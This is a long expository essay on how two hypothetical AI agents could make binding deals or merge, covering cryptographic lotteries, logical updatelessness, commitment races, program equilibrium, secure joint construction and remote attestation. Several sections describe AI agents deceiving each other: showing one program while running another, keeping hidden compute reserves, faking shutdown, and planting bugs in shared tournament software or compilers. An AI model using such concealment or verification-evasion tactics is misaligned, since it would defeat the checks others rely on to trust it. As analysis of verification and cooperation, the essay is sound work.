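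The breakthrough concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest distance between two points in such a grid is thought to be hard even for quantum computers, so new encryption standards rely on such problems. According to its title, the paper that Anthropic was about to publish gives quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for certain lattices with extra structure. Quasi-polynomial means that the running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger.

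Freedom Bunker reports that Aaronson said the breakthrough wouldn't immediately endanger the systems in use today. The breakthrough is still a reason for A and B to avoid puzzles with more structure than they need. They can't use factoring instead if either might have a large quantum computer, which could factor the modulus of a time-lock puzzle and let its owner skip the squarings.

Some delay functions assume that raising a number to a large power takes a certain number of steps in sequence. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker with enough parallel processors can compute the power in less time, which weakens three of these designs, Sloth++, Veedo and MinRoot. A rich agent could then buy enough processors to finish sooner, which a delay function is supposed to prevent.

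An attacker may also get around a hard problem without solving it. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack that breaks a basic form of RSA without factoring. For 1,024-bit keys it reduces the number of operations from 2^80 to 2^65, a factor of about 33,000, although the attacker must first get the system that holds the key to process billions of chosen numbers. Similarly, A might find out whether the smaller prime factor of a number leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4 without finding the factor itself. A would then know the lottery's result, which is only that one bit.

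A hash may not hide a message that is easy to guess. During the rumours about RSA, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted a hash of the unpublished lattice paper's title to show that he had a copy. Less than an hour later, Michael Debono posted a title with that hash, which he had found without reversing the hash function, presumably by trying likely titles. Syverson's remedy for messages from a small or predictable set is to add a long random string before hashing. A and B should do the same if they seal a number between 0 and 99, since either could otherwise find the other's number by hashing all hundred possibilities.

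### Where the puzzle comes from

Even a puzzle that nobody can solve quickly is unfair if A chose it for its answer. Cryptographers worried about something similar for more than twenty years. A US standard adopted in 2000 uses elliptic curves, a kind of equation, that a fixed procedure generates from "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. The procedure prevented the agency from writing down a weak curve directly, but the agency could have tried seeds until one produced a curve that only it knew how to attack, and some people suspected that it had.

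In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could work out where the seeds came from. If the agency had published a verifiable method for picking the seeds, people would have had much less reason to be suspicious.

A lottery is much easier to rig than a curve. Weak curves are presumably rare, so the agency might have had to try an enormous number of seeds. Half of all digits favour A, so A needs to check only two on average to find one that wins. If A proposes digit number 48,201,733,906 of pi and can't explain how it chose that position, B should assume that A already knows the digit.

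Using round numbers does little to stop A from picking a question that favours it, even though they look less suspicious. A could ask for the billionth or the ten-billionth digit of pi, e or the square root of 2. All six questions look natural, and there is a 98% chance that at least one of them favours A.

A and B can choose the question by writing down the rule that turns two numbers into a question, handing over all resources, and only then contributing a number each. Neither agent has to explain where its number came from. This method is safer than relying on an outside source, such as the stream of random numbers that NIST publishes, because an insider at NIST could know these numbers beforehand, as *A publicly verifiable protocol for random number generation* points out.

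## Agreements made before a mathematical fact is known

A lottery on a digit of pi works because A and B agree to it before either knows the digit. In March 2012 Dai asked what follows if they never made such an agreement but would have if given the chance.

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, A wakes up in control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Omega, a powerful being common in such thought experiments, says it put A in charge because it computed the millionth digit of pi and found that it was odd. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and put B in charge. A repeats the calculation and gets the same digit.

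| | Digit is odd | Digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the universe | A | B |
| If the controller keeps it | 10^10 paperclips | 10^10 staples |
| If the controller hands it over | 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

B then asks for the universe. B argues that before A knew the digit, A would have wanted a deal in which whichever agent gained control of the universe handed it to the other. Under that deal, A would have expected ½ × 10^20 paperclips instead of ½ × 10^10, ten billion times as many, and B's expected number of staples would have increased by the same factor. But A now knows that the digit is odd. A would lose 10^10 paperclips by handing over the universe, and B has nothing to give in return.

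### The argument for handing over the universe

An older puzzle, counterfactual mugging, has a similar structure but uses a coin. Omega tosses a fair coin and, if it lands tails, asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying loses you $100 and gains you nothing. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before the toss.

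A week after Dai's post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gave an argument for treating the digit like the coin. Applied to A and B, it goes like this:

1. A should always do what it would have committed itself to doing in advance.
2. Committing in advance is like writing a successor program that will make the decision later.
3. Suppose A writes this successor before it can compute the digit, although the successor will be able to.
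4. A then has only one thing to decide, which is whether the successor should hand over the universe if it finds itself in control.
5. If B's successor will follow the same policy, A's decision is a bet on the digit. A gains 10^20 paperclips if the digit is even and loses 10^10 if it is odd.
6. A thinks the two are equally likely, so it should take the bet. Its successor should therefore hand over the universe, even after proving that the digit is odd.

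The stakes are so uneven that A should take the bet as long as it gives an even digit a probability of more than about one in ten billion.

A participant in the discussion of Dai's post made the same point by arguing that an agent that would keep the universe would want to stop being that kind of agent. Suppose Omega describes the set-up to this agent before it can compute the digit, and offers to replace it with an AI that would hand the universe over. The agent should accept, since this gives it a 50% chance of 10^20 paperclips.

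### Objections to the argument

After a coin toss, A can still think that the coin might have landed the other way, but once A has proved that the digit is odd, an even digit is as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5. To honour the deal about pi, A would need to decide at the start how much it cares about each way mathematics might turn out, and keep caring forever about the ones it proves impossible. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* calls this conclusion startling, but doesn't find a way to avoid it.

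Dai worried about how far back to go. If A should act as if it didn't know the millionth digit of pi, should it also act as if it didn't know the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2? B could invent a deal about any fact that favours A. One participant suggested starting from what the AI's programmers knew when they wrote it. If they knew the first digit but not the millionth, only deals about the millionth would count. This may work for one agent, but A and B may have different programmers. If A's programmers had looked up the millionth digit, they would never have wanted the swap, while B's would have.

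Another suggestion was that a mathematical fact should be treated as a coin flip only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about how the agents behave. Nobody would have bet on the value of 1 + 1, because anyone able to consider the bet would already know the answer. But a fact that is hard for B to prove may be trivial for A, so agents with unequal computing power could still disagree about which deals count.

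A also needs a reason to think that B would have handed over the universe if the digit had been even. B would have checked the digit first, and a correct check would have shown that it was odd, so it's unclear what it means to ask what B would have done after confirming that it was even. Because the assumption that the digit is even is false, we can use it to prove both that B would have handed over the universe and that it wouldn't. One proposal is to believe whichever statement has the much shorter proof. One objection is that this could penalise an agent merely because there happened to be a short proof that the digit is odd.

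Whether A should cooperate may depend on how Omega chose the digit. One participant thought that A should cooperate if Omega picked the position at random, but not necessarily if it searched for a round-numbered position with an odd digit. Others pointed out that if similar games are happening in many universes, about half of them will favour each agent, so agents that swap will do better overall. This gives A a reason to hand over the universe without caring about impossible worlds, but the argument doesn't apply if Omega plays the game only once.

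A could also say that knowing it has won makes it stronger, and that B has lost leverage just as it would if A had acquired a bigger army. Strangely, learning the digit leaves both agents with worse prospects whichever way it turns out. The participant who proposed this explanation changed sides more than once and ended up confused about what A should do. The explanation is still a good description of what happens between agents that aren't updateless, and B would be unwise to rely on A being more generous.

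### Why signing first makes a difference

Suppose A and B merge before they know the digit and give their goals equal weight. When the joint agent finds that the digit is odd, it makes 10^20 staples, because it values them more than 10^10 paperclips. Any ratio of weights from 1:10 billion to 10 billion:1 would lead to the same choice. A may regret the merger, but it no longer controls anything. The joint agent doesn't have to honour a hypothetical promise or care about a world in which pi is different.

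If A and B never merged, A still has the universe, and B has to persuade A to honor the agreement they would have made. They can argue about what weights it would have set and which facts to ignore when working that out. A real agreement specifies the weights, and the agents made it with what they knew at the time. So A and B can benefit from a binding merger without first settling whether an agent should keep promises it never made.

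One difficulty is that neither agent owns the universe when it signs. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses a similar problem with deals that people might make before artificial general intelligence transforms the economy. A third party can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet, and common-law courts generally won't let people sign away income from a contract that nobody has made. A and B could avoid the problem if the joint agent replaced them completely, because neither would be left to receive the universe separately.

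Dai's two people who are building an AI together could fix their weights now, although they don't know how powerful the AI will be or how efficiently it can serve each goal. The pi problem shows what they might lose by leaving the weights to the AI. Suppose A and B merge early, but the joint agent applies Nash's rule after computing the digit, treating both fallbacks as zero. If it can divide the universe or draw lots for it, each agent gets half of its maximum. When the digit is odd, those halves are 5 × 10^9 paperclips and 5 × 10^19 staples.

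| Agreement | Paperclips A expects before it knows the digit |
|---|---|
| Merge early with equal weights | 5 × 10^19 |
| Merge early, apply Nash's rule later | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| Don't bargain until the digit is known | 5 × 10^9 |

Agents that merge early get about half of the possible gain even if they set the weights later. Setting the weights early as well gets them the other half, but it commits them to weights that may look badly wrong once they know more.

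### From bargained weights to a shared prior

Ngo listed five ways for idealised agents to merge, each of which tries to fix a problem with the one before. In the first, the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of the original agents' utilities, with weights set by bargaining. This misses gains if the agents disagree about the facts, so in the second proposal the weights shift towards the agent that forecasts better.

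Shifting weights still don't capture trades like the one in Dai's problem. A paperclip maximiser in a universe where staples are much easier to make might want to make staples, in exchange for staple maximisers making paperclips in universes where paperclips are easier. The agents can't contact each other, so each has to act on what it expects the other to do. This is called acausal trade. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats a similar kind of cooperation as a bargaining problem. An agent's own cooperation is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too, but the agent is uncertain about their values and circumstances, and they all still have to settle on a compromise.

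Ngo's third proposal is meant to capture these trades. The agents bargain over weights but keep any commitments that "logically earlier" versions of themselves would have made. Roughly, these are versions that had worked out fewer mathematical facts. A would then hand over the universe in Dai's problem. But if earlier commitments take priority, each agent has a reason to commit as early as possible.

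*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains how this can go wrong. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its choices will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats. The agent that commits first can therefore dictate terms. Being first depends on what the agents know, not on clock time. If A thinks about B long enough to discover B's commitment, A may have to give way, so A would rather commit before finding out. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and agents have an incentive to do it early, when they understand the least.

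Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's rule allows, and the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. Years later they meet and go to war. In the earlier example, where B could use at most 0.4 of the metal, Nash's rule gave A 0.6 and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gave A 0.7. If A insists on 0.7 and B punishes any demand above 0.6, they will fight even though both only meant to resist exploitation.

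Each agent could promise to back down if their demands clash, but the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this would encourage the other to demand more, so both may refuse. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he says he once resolved to be updateless and is now glad he had no way to make that binding. A merger would end the race between A and B, but the prospect of a merger may also start the race, because each agent will want to lock in its demands before talks begin.

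In Ngo's fourth proposal, agents also keep the commitments they would have made behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they were or what they valued. An agent that might turn out to be either A or B wouldn't want the two to fight a destructive war. But if agents ignore their values, beliefs and positions, their commitments depend entirely on their prior, and it isn't clear how they should choose one. His fifth proposal is to choose a prior that is clearly not tailored to anybody and is easy for many kinds of agents to reason about. Ngo admitted that this would take an impossible amount of computation.

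One reader replied that there might be five equally obvious priors. If A does slightly better under one of them, it can commit to accepting only that one, and the race to commit begins again. The reader also thought agents might want to make aggressive commitments even behind the veil. Suppose one possible agent's utility grows exponentially with the number of paperclips. Agents that might turn out to be this one could favour threats that benefit it enormously and harm everyone else. Someone answered that this would then be the best outcome overall, but the reader did not want to turn all their resources into paperclips.

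The disagreement is partly about units. An agent behind the veil can weigh a gain for A against a loss for B only on a common scale, so A and B must still agree on weights.

### Whether to merge early or late

Forethought's main example of an early deal involves the US and China. Each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, after which the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. Without a deal, each expects a utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, which is what it would get from a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each 5,000 units.

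Both sides would accept a wide range of deals while the odds are even. The range narrows as one side pulls ahead.

| Chance that the US wins | Smallest share the US would accept | Smallest share China would accept | Share left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

If the odds are even and both sides are waiting for news that will give one of them a 90% chance, the share left to bargain over will fall from 98% to 60% whichever side the news favours. Forethought proves that waiting for news never increases the expected size of this surplus, whatever the starting odds. The side that is ahead may want to wait for a stronger bargaining position, but the other can offer it a larger share to sign now.

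These gains depend on both sides disliking risk. If they valued resources linearly, as A and B value paperclips and staples, a 50% chance of everything would be worth about as much as a guaranteed half, so they would gain nothing by sharing. A and B still gain from the swap in Dai's problem because they don't know whose product the universe will suit.

Forethought also considers deals about theoretical questions. Ava's mathematical research depends on a conjecture being true, and Ben's depends on it being false. They can agree that the one whose research holds up will pay the other, but only before anyone settles the conjecture. In a version about morality, Ava and Ben will each have 50 units of resources. There is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case Ava would value each unit 100 times as much. Ben values resources equally either way. He could promise her all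 50 of his units if the theory is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. Her expected value would then rise from 545 to about 1,040, and his from 50 to 50.4. They could let an AI model that both trust decide whether the theory is correct.

The main argument for waiting is that people may agree to terms before they are wise enough to judge them. Somebody always loses a bet, but Forethought is more concerned about people who later realise they reasoned badly from what they knew at the time. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

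Forethought suggests safeguards, including tests of whether people understand a deal, limits on how much they can stake (such as 10% of their future resources), and agreements that expire. These don't fit a full merger well. If A and B each merge only 10% of their resources, the loser of a lottery can still fight with the other 90%. If the merger expires, the agents may spend its last years preparing for the next negotiation, and whichever has become stronger can demand better terms.

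A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post summarising the paper, suggested that the US and China jointly build one superintelligent AI aimed at "the good", which could also enforce other deals. Another reader wanted them to agree not to build such an AI until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe, and to decide later what it should do. Waiting would give the two countries time to learn, but they would lose any deals that depended on not knowing who would benefit.

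A and B could merge early and let the joint agent cancel or revise terms it later judges to be mistakes. Forethought proposes a similar clause, in which a future AI model decides whether the parties misjudged a deal. The joint agent would have to distinguish bad reasoning from bad luck. If A lost a bet on a digit of pi that it couldn't have computed, it should accept the loss. But if A could have computed the digit in a few seconds and didn't think to try, the joint agent might have grounds to change the terms.

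## Building the joint agent together and handing over resources

A merger binds A and B only if they can build the agent they agreed on and make sure it gets everything they own. They can't start by showing each other their code, because an agent can display one program and run another. Tim Freeman, who took part in the early discussions on SL4, proposed a way around this.

Suppose B wants to prove that it runs a certain program. A and B together monitor the manufacture of a new machine that runs this program. B then gives all its resources to the new machine and shuts down. A never finds out what the old B was running, but it doesn't need to, because it saw the code that now controls B's resources.

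Dai noticed that the same technology would let the agents merge, if A also gave its resources to the new machine and shut down. He called the technology secure joint construction. A merger then has four steps:

1. A and B bargain until they agree on a design.
2. They build the joint agent in a place they both monitor, and each checks that it runs the agreed code.
3. Each transfers all its resources to the joint agent.
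4. Both of them shut down.

Dai wanted to do without courts, and he left the bargaining in the first step as a separate problem.

In 2008 Dai had said only that checking a new agent seems much easier than checking an existing one. A participant in the discussion under *How could AIs see each other's source code?* gave a reason. If A inspects B at home, B controls what A sees and has an incentive to deceive it. If they build a third agent on neutral ground, neither has much control over the surroundings, and neither reveals much except the technology for cooperating. Another participant objected that the problem remains, since A must now trust the new agent instead of B. But A can know far more about the new machine, because A helped build it and B never had sole control of it. B may have spent years preparing its own hardware to fool inspectors.

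### A game with a construction service

Slepnev asked Dai for a model simple enough to program, and Dai described a three-stage game. Each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player may then transfer its resources to a machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. Finally, the machines and any players that kept their resources play a Prisoner's Dilemma.

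In the two-factory example, an agent cooperates by handing over its site and defects by keeping it. As before, each agent gets 60 million of its product if both cooperate and 30 million if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 90 million and the other gets nothing.

Suppose A submits a program that cooperates if both players have transferred their resources to its machine and defects otherwise. A then transfers its site. The table shows what B can do.

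| B's choice | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the same program and transfer | 60 | 60 |
| Submit the same program, keep its site and defect | 30 | 30 |
| Submit the same program, keep its site and cooperate | 90 | 0 |
| Submit a different program | 30 or more | 30 or less |

B does best by submitting the same program and transferring its site. The same is true for A, so these choices form an equilibrium. Once the machine exists, transferring is also safe. If B transfers too, A gets 60 million instead of 30 million, and if B doesn't, the machine defects on A's behalf, as A would have done itself.

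The game has other equilibria. If each agent expects the other to submit an unrelated program and keep its site, neither can do better than 30 million. The agents also have to agree on the exact text, because one extra comma would make the service build two machines, and both would defect.

Some equilibria favour one side. A program could let A keep both sites with probability one third and otherwise swap them. A would then expect 70 million paperclips and B 40 million staples, and B would still rather join than settle for 30 million. Dai's game therefore shows how A and B can enforce a deal, but they still have to choose which deal to enforce.

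The service is also a trusted third party. In a real merger A and B would have to do its job themselves.

### Agents that read each other's code

Other forum writers had approached cooperation by assuming that AIs know each other's source code. In the usual set-up, described in *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, each player writes a program that takes the other player's program as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect" as that player's move in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

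The simplest cooperative program checks whether the other program is identical to itself, cooperates if it is, and defects if it isn't. It needs a copy of its own text, which programmers can provide with a trick called quining. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither could do better by submitting something else. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of result "program equilibrium."

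A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will reject many partners that would have cooperated, but a looser test is easier to fool. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants searched the other program for a piece of text that by itself meant it would cooperate. He doubts that this quite makes sense but thinks such shortcuts could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation. An entrant could presumably cheat by putting the text in a line that never runs.

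Dai conjectured that AIs that can merge securely can cooperate in exactly the same ways as AIs that know each other's code. He argued that AIs that know each other's code will probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and that a group of machines running one procedure amounts to one machine spread over several places. He preferred to think about merging into a single machine because this sets aside the engineering problems of a spread-out one, such as telling friend from foe.

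A commenter called Benja formalized the conjecture for two players. In Benja's merger game, each player names a plan for both of them and a fallback for itself. If the plans match, the players carry out the plan. If not, each plays its fallback. Benja compared this with the game in which programs read each other.

Slepnev argued that both games have the same equilibrium outcomes, which are those that give each player at least its security level. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does, which is 30 million for each agent in the factory example. No equilibrium can give a player less, because that player would switch to the strategy that guarantees more. Any plan that gives both players at least their security levels can be an equilibrium, because each can threaten to push the other down to its security level if the other deviates. The threat is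 believable in the factory example, since carrying it out only means keeping one's own site. In other games, carrying out the threat may hurt the agent that made it, and the proof doesn't show that the agent would really do so.

Benja then noticed a problem for lotteries: the plans in the merger game could have each player toss a coin, but could not have both use the same coin. Suppose that, in Dai's example of the 60% goals, making either product can succeed only if both agents work on it. If each tosses its own coin, they both choose paperclips a quarter of the time and both choose staples a quarter of the time. A's chance of success is then 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.245 and B's is 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.2475, which is worse than the 0.3 each would have in a war. With one shared coin, their chances are 0.49 and 0.495.

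Programs that read each other can make a shared random choice by each including a number and using the sum modulo n. Benja therefore proposed that a plan in the merger game could also be a lottery over joint moves. Slepnev proved that this change makes the two abilities equally powerful. Both can produce any lottery that gives each player at least its security level on average. Dai agreed and saw no reason why A and B couldn't program a joint machine with such a lottery. He added that the method of summing numbers works only if the agents swap programs simultaneously.

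### Where the two approaches differ in practice

The proof begins after the agents have submitted their programs, so it doesn't cover how each agent learns what the other is running. One commenter worried that an AI able to prove what code it runs without the other's consent could rewrite itself to accept only an unfair deal, then prove that it had done so. The other AI would have to take the deal or get nothing. Someone replied that this works only on agents that give in to such commitments. Joint construction doesn't add to the danger, because A and B agree on the design before they build anything.

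Another reader thought A and B could get the same result by being replaced one at a time, as in Freeman's proposal. Each replacement would be almost identical to the original, with an added promise to cooperate once the other agent has been replaced too. This should work, but one agent has to go first, and they need two monitored constructions instead of one.

Letting the other side read your code can also expose your secrets. In a different discussion, one participant suggested that AIs send simple negotiating programs into a closed arena that reveals only the verdict. A sceptic asked why anyone would respect the verdict. An AI could send a negotiator that knows nothing about its real plans, collect the concessions, and cheat later. A merger avoids this problem if the joint agent already controls the resources, because the deal then doesn't depend on either side complying later.

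### Sabotaged tools and parts

Both agents have to understand the design, which may be hard for the less intelligent one. Even if both understand it, the machine they build may not match the design.

One commenter imagined a cheat in a tournament for programs that read each other. The cheat submits an honest cooperative program, but plants a bug in the tournament software that garbles every program passed to the cheat's program. The other player's program identifies the cheat's program as cooperative and cooperates, while the cheat's program can't identify the garbled code as cooperative and defects. Nobody could find the fraud by reading the submitted programs, because the bug is in the tournament software.

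Compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run, offer a similar opportunity. Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, showed that a sabotaged compiler can add a back door to the programs it translates. It can also add the sabotage to each new version of itself, so the source code doesn't need to contain it.

In 2009 David A. Wheeler described a way to test whether a compiler really came from its stated source code. Suppose A supplies the compiler. A and B translate its source code with an unrelated compiler that B supplies, then use the result to translate the same source code again. If A's compiler came from that source code and always gives the same output for the same input, the final result should match it bit for bit. In a comment on Wheeler's work, sourcejedi (2009), in *Open Source Software connection*, observed that this lets you test two compilers even if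 both are malicious, as long as they are malicious in different ways.

This test suits A and B. A back door that helps A make paperclips is useless to B, so the two agents are unlikely to plant the same one. The test could still fail if both compilers came from the same developer and shared a flaw that neither agent knew about.

The agents also need to check the joint agent's parts. One forum participant suggested a "split and choose" proof that the agents have installed the design they agreed on. Suppose A supplies 100 processors, and B picks one at random for the joint agent and takes the other 99 apart. If A has tampered with one processor, there is a 1% chance that B picks it for the joint agent. If A has tampered with two or more, B is certain to find at least one. This assumes that B can recognise tampering and that A can't swap the chosen processor afterwards.

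Finally, whoever monitors the construction might steal the other's secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, outlines a monitored facility for present-day AI that addresses a similar problem. The facility discloses only information that the parties have agreed on beforehand, and no confidential data leaves it, even in encrypted form. The design is still at an early stage, and readers are invited to look for weaknesses in it before anyone tests it in a laboratory. A and B would face a further difficulty, because their joint agent must eventually leave the facility and will take everything it knows with it.

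### Who hands over first

Once the joint agent exists, A may hesitate to transfer its resources before B does. Dai solves this by programming the joint agent to act exactly as A would if B fails to transfer, and as B would if A fails to transfer. It carries out the agreed plan only if both have transferred. A can then go first without risk, because the joint agent is just a new version of A until B follows.

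For this to work, the joint agent must contain everything A would need to pursue its own goal. It must also be able to tell whether B has transferred its resources. Finally, it needs a deadline. Without one, B could wait for years to see how its prospects turned out, and join only if they were poor.

Slepnev proposed that the agents transfer their resources gradually. Suppose each agent divides its site into ten equal workshops. They take turns handing over one workshop at a time, starting with A, and production begins once the transfers end. The joint agent uses A's southern workshops to make staples and B's northern workshops to make paperclips. For each workshop A hands over, A loses 3 million paperclips and B gains 6 million staples, and the reverse is true for B's workshops.

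For now, suppose the joint agent uses whatever it has received in this way, even if one side stops.

| When B stops | A's paperclips (millions) | B's staples (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| After A's 1st workshop | 27 | 36 |
| After A's 5th workshop | 39 | 48 |
| After A's 9th workshop | 51 | 60 |
| After A's 10th workshop | 54 | 63 |
| Never | 60 | 60 |

If B expects A to continue for as long as B does, B usually loses more than it saves by stopping early. Stopping benefits B only at the very end, when B can keep its last workshop and lose nothing.

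But A can foresee this. If B is going to keep its last workshop, A gets 57 million paperclips by keeping its own last workshop and 54 million by handing it over, so A will keep it. B can foresee that and will stop one step earlier, and by the same reasoning neither agent will hand over even its first workshop. Smaller steps don't change this. With 100 steps, B gains only 0.3 million staples by keeping its last piece, but two agents that care only about the total will still reason backwards from that gain. Gradual transfer on its own therefore limits how much A can lose at each step, but doesn't give perfectly calculating agents a reason to start.

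### Making every deviation help the other side

Slepnev claimed that A and B don't need to prove to each other that they are rational, because they can design the process so that any deviation by one helps the other. For example, suppose A has handed over all ten of its workshops and B stops after nine.

| What the joint agent does if B stops | A's paperclips (millions) | B's staples (millions) |
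|---|---|---|
| Keeps making both products | 54 | 63 |
| Makes only paperclips | 84 | 3 |
| Uses each agent's workshops for that agent | 30 | 30 |

If the joint agent makes only paperclips, B loses 57 million staples by stopping, and A gains 24 million paperclips. The same rule in reverse would deter A. At every stage, the agent that stops gets at most 30 million and the other gets at least that many, so Slepnev is right about this kind of cheating.

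But the rule also gives A a reason to make B look like a cheat. Once A has handed over seven workshops, it does better if B seems to stop than if the merger succeeds. A might cut the cable that carries B's next transfer, or claim that a workshop arrived broken. If an earthquake stopped B's transfer, the joint agent would have to decide whether B was to blame.

Dai's rule, the last in the table, is safer. B loses 30 million staples by stopping, and A loses 30 million paperclips if B seems to stop, so neither wants the transfer to fail. Its weakness is that either agent can leave without penalty until the last transfer, and might do so if it hears good news about its own prospects. A and B could discourage this with a fine that neither receives. For example, if the joint agent left one of B's workshops idle, B would get 27 million staples and A would still get 30 million paperclips.

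An answer in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* gives an example with a much harsher penalty. Two governments that distrust each other exchange hostages in a neutral country, and each brings extra hostages and publicly threatens to shoot them if the exchange goes wrong. Like the joint agent that makes only paperclips, this threat works well unless somebody makes a mistake.

One commenter pointed out that A and B can transfer all their resources at once if the rule ensures that neither loses any fraction by going first. Taking small steps is still a useful test of the joint agent, because if it misuses the first workshop, A has lost only a tenth of its site. But a well-designed back door would stay hidden until the joint agent had everything.

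### Hidden reserves and surviving originals

The joint agent can't respond to cheating it doesn't notice, whatever its rules are. For example, B might hand over the ten workshops A knows about and keep an eleventh.

PaulK, another participant in the same discussion, proposed that each agent keep detailed logs of its computation, which the other could check against the agreed code and visible behaviour. He pointed out that this can prove that an agent is running certain code, but not that it is running nothing else. To rule out other code, A would have to know B's total computing power. If B has 100 units and the agreed program uses 70, A could demand that B use the other 30 on a task that is hard to do but easy to check, such as reversing hash functions.

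One reader replied that B might have a faster method or better hardware than A realises, and could finish the task with capacity to spare. A also can't measure the capacity of a computer it doesn't know about. Someone else thought that an agent kept so busy would be vulnerable. PaulK agreed, and could imagine the method being used only briefly, or by a strong party that protects a much weaker one in return.

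A and B could also punish any hidden reserve that is discovered later. Suppose B has a secret workshop that can make 6 million staples in addition to the joint agent's 60 million, and B gets nothing if the joint agent finds it. B then expects 66 million staples times the chance that the workshop stays hidden. This is less than 60 million if the chance of discovery is above about 9%, so even a fairly weak search can deter a small reserve.

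The penalty works only on an agent that has something to lose, so it won't deter the loser of a lottery between pure goals.

Slepnev's process ends with both original agents shutting down. A reader objected that one of them might only pretend to shut down. This is less of a problem if the transfer was complete, because the joint agent then owns the computers the originals run on and can switch them off. Someone else argued that the originals don't need to shut down, since a successor with the resources of both would outcompete them.

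So a surviving original is mainly dangerous if it has a hidden reserve. A copy of B on a secret computer would know the joint agent's design in detail, including any weaknesses that B noticed and didn't mention. The joint agent should therefore change its passwords and look for flaws in its defences as soon as it takes over.

### Merging at a distance

If A and B are far apart, they may have trouble agreeing that the handover has happened. Suppose each will transfer its resources only when it is certain that the other will too. A sends a message that it is ready, and B sends a receipt. B doesn't know whether the receipt arrived, so A sends a receipt for the receipt, which may also get lost. However many receipts they exchange, the sender of the last one can't be sure that it arrived. A cheat can also pretend that a message never reached it. One commenter gave the example of a party that arranges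 to be out of town when the decisive message comes.

A joint agent in one place makes this easier. It can wait until a deadline, count what it has received, and then either carry out the merger or act for each agent separately, so A and B don't have to be certain about each other.

The two agents still have to build the joint agent somewhere, and one of them may be unable to visit. A forum participant described a way to test a processor at a moderate distance by timing it. A writes a program that takes 10 seconds on a known type of processor and then outputs a secret that identifies the program to A. If B's machine replies after 10.5 seconds, and the fastest known simulator would have taken 20, B probably ran the program on the real processor. B could still cheat if it had secretly built a faster chip or put a back door in the real one.

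Over interstellar distances, a single joint agent would react too slowly. If B's site were four light years away, the joint agent would learn of a breach there four years late, and its response would take at least another four years to arrive. A and B would do better to build a copy of the joint agent at each site.

One participant asked what would keep two such copies from drifting apart. Dai expected that AIs capable of merging would solve such problems themselves. The copies would at least start with the same goal, so they would have less reason to cheat each other than A and B had. But A would also have to send an observer to the distant site that could detect any sabotage without being able to consult A.

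## What a weaker agent can check about a stronger one

Suppose A is building a joint agent with B, which is much more capable. Before A hands over its factory, it wants to know that the new machine runs the agreed code and that this code will pursue the agreed goal. If the merger depends on a hard computation, such as finding the digit of pi that decides a lottery, A also wants to know that the answer is correct. These three claims need different kinds of evidence.

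| What A wants to know | Evidence A can use | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The machine runs the agreed code | Monitored construction, or a signed report from a trusted chip | Somebody has tampered with the machine or stolen the chip's key |
| The code produced this answer | A mathematical proof, or a challenge from a rival who repeated the computation | The answer is correct but the code is harmful |
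| The code will pursue the agreed goal | A proof about the code, or a study of the agent's internals | The goal isn't written in a form that A can read |

Two agents running identical code can have different goals. One forum writer imagined two copies of a program that tries to gain resources for itself. If the copies share an environment, they will compete, because "itself" refers to a different agent in each copy. A could check every line of such a program, install it at two distant sites, and end up with two joint agents in conflict with each other.

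### Signed reports from a trusted chip

Remote attestation lets A check the code on a machine that it can't visit. It usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in a protected part of the chip and vouches for the public key that matches it.
2. A sends the machine a fresh random number, so that B can't reply with an old report.
3. The protected part of the chip computes a hash of the program the machine has loaded, and signs the hash together with A's number.
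4. A checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed code.

A now has to trust the chip and everyone who handled its key. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document on attestation, warns that an attacker who compromises the protected part of the chip or the factory process can forge reports. If the factory installs the key from outside the chip, it needs other keys to do so securely, and someone must have installed those securely too. The chip may also have measured the program long before it signs the report, so the random number proves only that the signature is new. Even an accurate report can help an attacker by revealing that the machine runs software with a known weakness.

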